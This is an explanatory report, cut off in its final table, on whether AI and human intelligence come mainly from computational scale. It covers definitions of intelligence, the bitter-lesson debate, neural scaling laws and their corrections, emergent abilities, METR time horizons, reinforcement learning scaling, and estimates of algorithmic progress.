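# Does intelligence come mainly from scale and speed, and what would that say about human uniqueness?

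## What does it mean to say that intelligence comes from scale and speed?

The scale view of intelligence holds that minds and machines become more intelligent chiefly through more computation, more data and faster processing, and that clever design plays a smaller part. It began as a minority opinion among researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), but in the 2020s companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, based their spending on it. It has also become an argument about human uniqueness. If machines can match human performance in many fields mainly by being scaled up, the human brain may be a large version of something ordinary, and people may have thought too highly of themselves.

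That argument combines three separate claims. The first is about engineering, that scale drives the progress of machines. The second is about biology, that scale explains human intelligence. The third, that people are less special than they supposed, is partly a claim about value, so measurements of machines alone could not establish it.

### How a language model works

Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. A network's architecture is the way its parts are arranged and connected. Most large language models use an architecture from 2017 called the transformer.

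Before training, the network's parameters are random and its output is gibberish. Engineers split a huge body of text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every point in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. After billions of these corrections, the predictions are good.

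*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3, describes what a language model learns as its error falls. The error is measured in bits per character, which is roughly how much information the model still lacks about the next character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Once the model has learned that *e* is more common than *z* and that a space appears about every five characters, the error falls to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. After that, even important improvements lower the error only slightly. A model that always gives a woman named Janelle the right pronoun beats one that picks pronouns at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the difference. People reach about 0.7 bits. The errors that still separate a good model from a person involve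 things like who in the story is still alive, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer, and Branwen argues that a model would need understanding to eliminate them all.

Branwen admits to having long found this argument unpersuasive. Perfect prediction may well require intelligence, but that doesn't show whether a network could become intelligent with a feasible amount of text and computation. GPT-3's results changed Branwen's mind.

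Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers usually add further stages after the first, including practice on tasks where successful attempts earn a reward, and then fix the parameters. To answer a question, the trained model reads it, produces one token, adds that token to the text and runs again. The computation this takes is inference compute, and a model uses more of it when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

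### Scale is an amount, speed is a rate

The scale of a training run is the total computation it uses, and speed determines only how soon the run finishes. Branwen puts GPT-3's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, so the total is about 3 × 10^23 operations. One such machine would have needed ten years. A hundred working together would have needed about five weeks and produced essentially the same model.

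Speed still matters. Training has to finish in a practical amount of time, so the speed and price of chips determine how large a training run is feasible. A trained model or a person also often has to act within a time limit. But if a slow mind and a fast one both always reach the right answer, they differ only in speed, not in the quality of their answers. Calling a brain or machine "more powerful" can blur this distinction.

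### What is supposed to be growing?

The scale view needs some account of intelligence, and researchers have offered many. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled the expert definitions they had collected into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding K. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition and leave practical tests for later.

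On this account, an agent's intelligence does not depend on its inner workings or the resources it uses. Legg and Hutter imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. They say its smaller brain would not lead us to rank it above the human. By the same reasoning, needing a warehouse of chips does not make a machine less intelligent.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that performance is the wrong thing to look at. An engineer can "buy" skill at nearly any task, either by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited practice. Chollet's illustration is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in its memory and repeats the stored response. Given enough recorded play it could master any video game, and it would have gained nothing that carried over to another task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency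 in acquiring new skills. In outline, a system's score on a task is

(skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over some chosen range of tasks. A learner that needs ten examples outranks one that needs ten million, provided that they reach the same skill from similar starting knowledge.

The scale view does well under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence but only partly under Chollet's, which treats data and computation differently. Chollet's formula has data in the denominator, so a model that improves merely because it has seen more examples of a task has not become more intelligent. He mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions to the definition but leaves them out of the main formula. If a larger network learns more from the same text, it is therefore more intelligent by both definitions. The two definitions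 disagree about data, which matters because language models have been trained on so much of it.

Both definitions yield a number, but the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single number can measure general intelligence. They accept that intelligence is a capacity to achieve goals by using information. But there are enormously many goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort and weight them, so two about equally plausible models of general intelligence will give the same system very different scores. The problem is especially serious for current AI, which they call "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some tasks, worse than an ordinary adult at others, and liable to mistakes that few people would make. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a similar problem with their own formula. The value of K depends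 on the choice of a reference computer, and changing the computer can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, also argues that even a correct ranking by intelligence would not show how much more intelligent one system is than another. Brock draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, for whom an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones, as lengths are. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, but its steps are not equal amounts of hardness. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Brock is criticizing a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), in *Three Observations*, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources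 used to train and run it. Read literally, this means that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, but nobody has shown what equal amounts of intelligence would be. Researchers can measure prediction error, and the scaling laws relate that error, rather than intelligence, to model size, data and training compute.

These objections weaken the scale view less than they may seem to. If a new model beats its predecessor at every task, it is more capable however the tasks are weighted, and saying so requires no exact scale of intelligence. But when a model is compared with a person, each usually does better at some tasks, so whether the model is more intelligent depends on which tasks are chosen.

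### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the scale view is that increasing scale is the most reliable way to improve a given method. The strong form is that scale is nearly all there is to intelligence. Someone can accept the weak form and still think the next large advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet, but if the strong form is right, such ideas will contribute little.

Researchers were arguing about this half a century ago. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec treated processing power as central to intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas then current might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. McCarthy also suspected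 that the computers of 1976 would be enough if people programmed them well, which is nearly the opposite of the strong form. Moravec still held his position in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he argued that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would have the power to match the brain in the 2020s.

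The best-known statement of the case is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial, error and reward. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and repeatedly found the same pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a more general method that can use much more computation overtakes it. Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades but looks fixed over the length of a typical project, so adding human knowledge seems to be the only way to improve a program.

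In chess, the first example, the program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, examining possible continuations many moves deep. Researchers who had spent years encoding the special structure of the game complained that this was brute force, and that people did not play that way. Some twenty years later the same thing happened in Go, where search was combined with learning from self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is. Sutton sees similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem able to use computation without limit.

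Board games are favorable test cases for this argument because the rules are exact and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. Sutton's essay compares methods and finds only that general ones win as computation grows. People still had to invent learning from self-play, and Sutton asks researchers to build in "meta-methods" for making discoveries. The history supports the weak form of the claim and a preference for general methods, but not the strong form.

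The roboticist Brooks, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), answered within days that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. Image-labelling networks owed much of their success to convolution, a design feature that engineers built in so that the network would not have to learn that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. People also chose the training procedure, assembled the data sets and wrote the labels. Where they had built in too little, networks could make absurd mistakes. One network for self-driving cars took a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a method, including electricity. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

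The argument from convolution has held up poorly. Sutton had already granted that vision networks kept convolution as built-in structure, and a year later Branwen could point to transformers that performed competitively on images with the same simple architecture used for text. Brooks's remark about data has held up better, because language models learn from an immense amount of human writing.

Branwen's essay argued for something closer to the strong form. GPT-3 was designed much like GPT-2, but it could pick up tasks it had not been trained for from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen concluded that intelligence may be "just" simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at enormous scale, and compared large networks with human brains, which look much like enlarged primate brains. (Branwen uses "strong" and "weak" a little differently. The essay's "weak scaling hypothesis",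 which Branwen attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, is that researchers must invent the components of a mind one by one, after which each can be scaled up.) Chollet's formula gives a reason for some caution about how much GPT-3 learned from those few examples, because it had already been trained on a large part of the internet, and anything relevant in that text counts as prior knowledge.

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted language models were an example of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, he said, but they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of the old mistake of building in human knowledge. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience,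 and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after practising with rewards. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation than to learning how the physical world behaves, and that researchers who start from human knowledge have in practice become stuck there. He added that the bitter lesson was an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

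Sutton and Brooks came to agree that a great deal of human thought enters these systems through the data. Brooks concluded that human ingenuity is indispensable, while Sutton concluded that the method is temporary. In either case, the success of language models is weaker evidence for the strong form of the claim than their size suggests, because scaling them up included giving them more recorded human intelligence.

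### Three ways in which people might be unique

The claim that human thought is unique can be about its level, its mechanism or its standing. It is unique in level if people can do things that nothing else can do, or can do some things better than anything else. It is unique in mechanism if people think by a process that no animal or machine shares. It is unique in standing if being able to think as they do gives people special moral worth or a special place in the order of things.

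Human beings could be unique in their level of ability, the mechanism behind it, or their moral standing, and evidence about one of these does not settle the others. When people lost first place at chess in 1997, their level relative to machines changed, but their moral standing did not. Their mechanism also remained different from the machine's, since, as Chollet observes, people use planning, perception and several kinds of learning to play chess, and the machine played without them.

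Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a related distinction between outwardly familiar intelligence, which acts as ours does, and inwardly familiar intelligence, which works as ours does. Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, assesses only outward behavior, as do examinations.

This difference came up in Sutton and Patel's interview. Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer on the surface". Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. They could both be right, because Sutton was talking about mechanism and Patel about level. A modest addition to an ordinary mammalian brain might greatly expand what the animal can do.

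Moral standing is harder to connect with evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if intelligence matters morally for its own sake, a highly intelligent machine might have a claim on us however strange its abilities. If it matters because, in the creatures we know, it goes together with sentience or membership in a moral community, then a machine could be intelligent without having either. Choosing between these views requires a moral argument about why intelligence should count, which benchmark scores and brain scans can't provide.

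## How does performance change as models, data and computing power grow?

A language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model, train it on more text and use more computation. The curve is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small training runs and use it to forecast the result of a large one. Scaling laws are the best evidence for the weak form of the scale view, and they also show how quickly the returns diminish.

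They predict the loss, a measure of error on text. If the model gives the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large sample. An average loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Branwen's bits per character measure the same thing in another unit.

### How to spend a training budget

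Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Where data and computation were plentiful, the loss followed a power law:

L = (Nc / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and Nc is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a cut of about 5%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The loss followed similar laws for data and training compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. The shape of the network made much less difference. A wide network with only 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

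Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most additional compute for a larger model, so that ten times the compute would mean a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3, but both learned from only about 300 billion tokens.

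Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four.

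Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Engineers shrink it during a run so that the parameters settle. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so measurements taken partway through underestimated how well a model could do with less data. Many of their models were also very small. Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), later reproduced Kaplan's result and removed the possible causes one at a time. They found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little, and that the disagreement came from an undercount of the computation in the last layer, a warm-up period too long for small models, and settings not tuned to each model size.

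### The formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in one equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these added losses are, while a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

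For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty comes to 0.0835 and the data penalty to 0.1632. Adding E gives a loss of 1.937. Now suppose the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, so that size and data each grow by √10, or about 3.16. The penalties fall to 0.0564 and 0.1182, and the loss falls to 1.865. The model's typical probability for the right token has risen from 14.4% to 15.5%. Further tenfold increases buy less each time:

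| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes a little under 30% of the remaining loss above E, so each further improvement of the same size needs a larger multiple of compute than the last. The first fall of 0.072 took ten times the compute. A second fall of that size would take about 35 times as much compute as the first, and a third about 3,500 times as much as that. A fourth is impossible because it would take the loss below E. These figures lie far outside the range of the experiments, but the pattern follows from the form of the equation.

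The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published graph and refitted the equation. They noticed that the original margins of error were so narrow that getting them would have taken about 600,000 experiments. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

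With the corrected constants, the predicted loss in the worked example falls from 1.974 to 1.921. The floor is higher, so Chinchilla was only about 0.16 above it, rather than the 0.25 implied by the published constants. Scaling this recipe therefore had less left to gain. The correction still supports the team's advice on how to divide computing power between model size and data. Hoffmann's equation had recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the team's two other methods agreed with 20. The corrected equation also gives about 20.

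That figure minimizes only the cost of training. A company that expects heavy use of a model may train a smaller one, which is cheaper to run, on far more text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### Why the curves are smooth

Researchers have no agreed explanation for these power laws, but several theories trace them to the structure of the data. Sharma and Kaplan, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), treat learning as approximating a function over a space with d dimensions. The network in effect divides the space into patches and makes a simple approximation on each. Halving the width of the patches requires 2^d times as many, so progress is slow when d is large. The theory predicts an exponent of about 4/d, so Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would correspond to roughly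 50 dimensions.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues instead suppose that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some pieces, such as common grammar, help predict many tokens, and others help predict very few. If the usefulness of the k-th most useful piece is proportional to k^−(1+a), and the model learns the most useful pieces first, then after it has learned n pieces, the loss it can still remove is proportional to n^−a. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the total loss follows a power law even though the model learns each piece in a jump. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Bordelon and colleagues get smooth curves without any jumps in learning, from networks that learn strong, broad patterns before faint ones.

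Each of these theories could be right about some part of learning. In all of them, the exponent depends on how the data are structured, so the slope of a scaling curve partly reflects the structure of human text. Besiroglu's correction therefore mattered for theory as well as engineering, because theorists had been using Hoffmann's fitted exponents.

### Small falls in loss and sudden new abilities

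A fall in loss from 1.937 to 1.865 can matter for the same reason Janelle's pronouns did. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens do not depend on any particular skill. Suppose a skill affects one token in a thousand, and learning it raises the model's probability for the right token from 10% to 90% in those cases. The average loss would fall by only about 0.002, so a fall of 0.072 could come from learning about thirty such skills.

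In 2022, new abilities also seemed to arrive without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply.

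Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 59%. When they gave partial credit for the same arithmetic answers, scores rose gradually instead of jumping. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests involved two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

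This explains much of the sharpness, but the abilities are still real, since someone who needs a correct sum has no use for four correct digits out of five. It also doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues plotted test scores against pre-training loss, the loss at the end of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, and on some tests they stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the specific wrong answers listed.

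Researchers can therefore forecast a larger model's loss far better than its abilities. There may be no fact about how suddenly an ability "really" appears. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) finds that benchmarks share the problem Brock raised about intelligence, in that they rank models without measuring the distance between them. Lewis gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where even a low success rate would be transformative, and raising it after that might matter much less.

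### Time horizons in November 2026

The evaluation organization METR measures progress by the length of tasks AI models can complete, which is easier to interpret. It records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster than a person would.

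The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The difficulty of a tenfold increase in the horizon also depends on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician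 Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Time horizons are much shorter for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, estimated from a general capability index, with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that real work is messier than the benchmark tasks, so the 27-hour figure should be read as a result for well-specified tasks with checkable answers.

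METR's trend also differs from Kaplan's in that it plots ability against release date. Developers change compute, data and methods all at once between releases, so horizons can grow rapidly even if returns to compute diminish steeply.

### The shift to reinforcement learning

Until late 2024, nearly all training compute went to pre-training. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that growth in pre-training then stalled and developers turned to reinforcement learning. In *How well does RL scale?*, he estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on it as small compared with pre-training, but in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* found the laboratories concentrating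 on expanding it. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor has disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the base model.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's capability, even when pre-training loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) discusses internal measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic recently released. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A scaling law for pre-training would have predicted almost no improvement. In the same measurements, lower loss accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, which suggests that pre-training still works.

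Reinforcement learning seems to have a scaling law of a different shape. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted the share of problems a model solves with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 the starting score, Rmax the ceiling, Cmid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s the steepness. For example, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80%, with s = 1, reaches 50% at Cmid, about 75% with ten times that compute, and about 79% with a hundred times. After that, more compute barely raises the score.

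It is harder to tell whether current training is near such a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simple rule under which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budgets of most researchers, so data like these can't show how far away the ceiling is. In mathematics, the forecasts held up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less dependable for coding and planning. Any score with a maximum of 100% must also flatten eventually, even if the model would keep improving at harder problems.

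Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a more general reason to expect poor returns. A model learns from every token in pre-training, whereas in reinforcement learning an attempt at a long task may run to a million tokens and end in a single pass or fail, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides around a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training, and expects the gap to widen as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models. A single bit of information about whether a whole program works may also be more useful to the model than many bits about the next word.

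### Are the returns shrinking?

Under the formula, each further increase in compute reduces loss by less, but the growth of ability over time had not visibly slowed by November 2026. Early that year, *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast that horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of compute. That slowdown had not appeared by November, when a doubling time of 3.6 months meant that horizons were still growing about tenfold a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's separate assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with no strong diminishing returns evident.

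METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI helping with AI research. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of improvement in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so later. If so, the fast pace partly reflects the large early gains from a new method, and it could slow as those gains shrink. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this explanation some support, because it finds the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

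### What a smooth curve leaves out

The constants in a scaling law are specific to one architecture, training procedure and body of text. The law predicts how performance changes as developers increase model size, data and computing power while keeping the same design. Because the design stays the same, a scaling law can't test the strong form of the view that intelligence comes mainly from scale.

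When researchers change the recipe, they get a different curve. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, which matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute. In reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues found that some recipes level off at higher performance than others, so a flattening curve may reflect the limit of one recipe rather than of the whole approach.

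The gains from scale and from better methods can also depend on each other. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" network, which uses only some of its parts for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers who tested the method only on small models would see little reason to keep it. The gain at 10^25 operations depends on both the method and the scale, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

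## How much of AI's progress came from computing power, and how much from better methods?

A scaling law describes a single set of methods, but over the past decade developers kept changing their methods while they increased compute. The steady improvement in models therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed. Researchers usually compare the two in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a better method reduces the training compute needed for the same performance.

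Suppose an old method needs 10^20 operations to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 5 × 10^19. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. A developer who uses it with 10^20 operations gets a model that would have required 2 × 10^20 with the old method, and researchers call that larger figure the effective compute. Calculating effective compute this way assumes that the new method reduces the required operations by the same fraction at every scale, and much of the disagreement about the history of AI is about whether that is true.

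### The estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and training tokens both count for more with each passing year. A billion parameters in 2020 would then do the work of a larger number in 2015. The growth rate that best fits the data is their estimate of progress in methods. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023 that makes between 14 and 15 halvings, or a gain of about 22,000 times. (Later writers usually attach the figure to 2012–2023, the span of the whole data set.)

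The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. That is about 10.3 tenfold increases, 6 of which came from compute. In a separate calculation from the fitted formula, scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance, and methods accounted for the rest.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. In the published version of the paper, the halving time also has a wide margin of error, from 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, the gain over nine years would be only about 30-fold. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, since both reduce the amount of data a model needs.

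A deeper problem is that the formula assumes all models released at the same time used equally good methods, when some laboratories plainly had better methods than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories decide how much to spend after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If those with good methods feel less need for huge data sets, models trained on small data sets will do surprisingly well and those trained on large ones surprisingly badly. Data will then seem to help less than it does, and the formula will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best methods tend to go with the largest data sets, it will attribute too little. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could show up as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on whether better methods went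 with larger or smaller data sets.

Whitfill has one piece of evidence that the actual error made the estimate too high. When experimenters hold the method fixed and vary only the data, the exponent for data is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from historical records, and they attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their sample. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so it could be nine times too high. Because growth compounds, dividing the rate by nine would reduce the total gain from a factor of 22,000 to a factor of about 3. Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as a first pass. A total of 3 is also hard to believe, since direct tests of the transformer alone find a larger gain. But Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 estimate, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the objection is potentially devastating.

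### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a more direct approach and trained models with the old methods. Their first experiments were ablations, in which they replaced one part of a modern system with an older version and measured how much more compute the system needed to reach the same loss. They did this with the simple function each unit applies to its input, how the network represents word order, the steps that keep its internal numbers in a workable range, the learning rate schedule, and the rule for adjusting the parameters.

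Most of these improvements gave gains of less than a factor of 2. Together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, they gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and anyone who multiplies published gains will get too high a total. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research: about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

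The researchers found much of the missing factor when they trained the networks at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute with either network.

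The gap between the transformer and the LSTM widens with more compute because the transformer's loss falls faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that no model can get its loss below 1.9. The loss above that floor fell as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Halving it therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The refinements made after 2017 moved the transformer's curve without making it much steeper, since a transformer with its main components put back to their early versions had an exponent of −0.089.

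Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that grows with scale, which comes from how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan's advice wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but the waste grew with the compute budget, so developers with more compute gained more by switching to Hoffmann's advice. Gundlach's team calculated this gain from the Chinchilla formula rather than by training models.

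Finally, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget:

| Change | Gain at a 2023 budget | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

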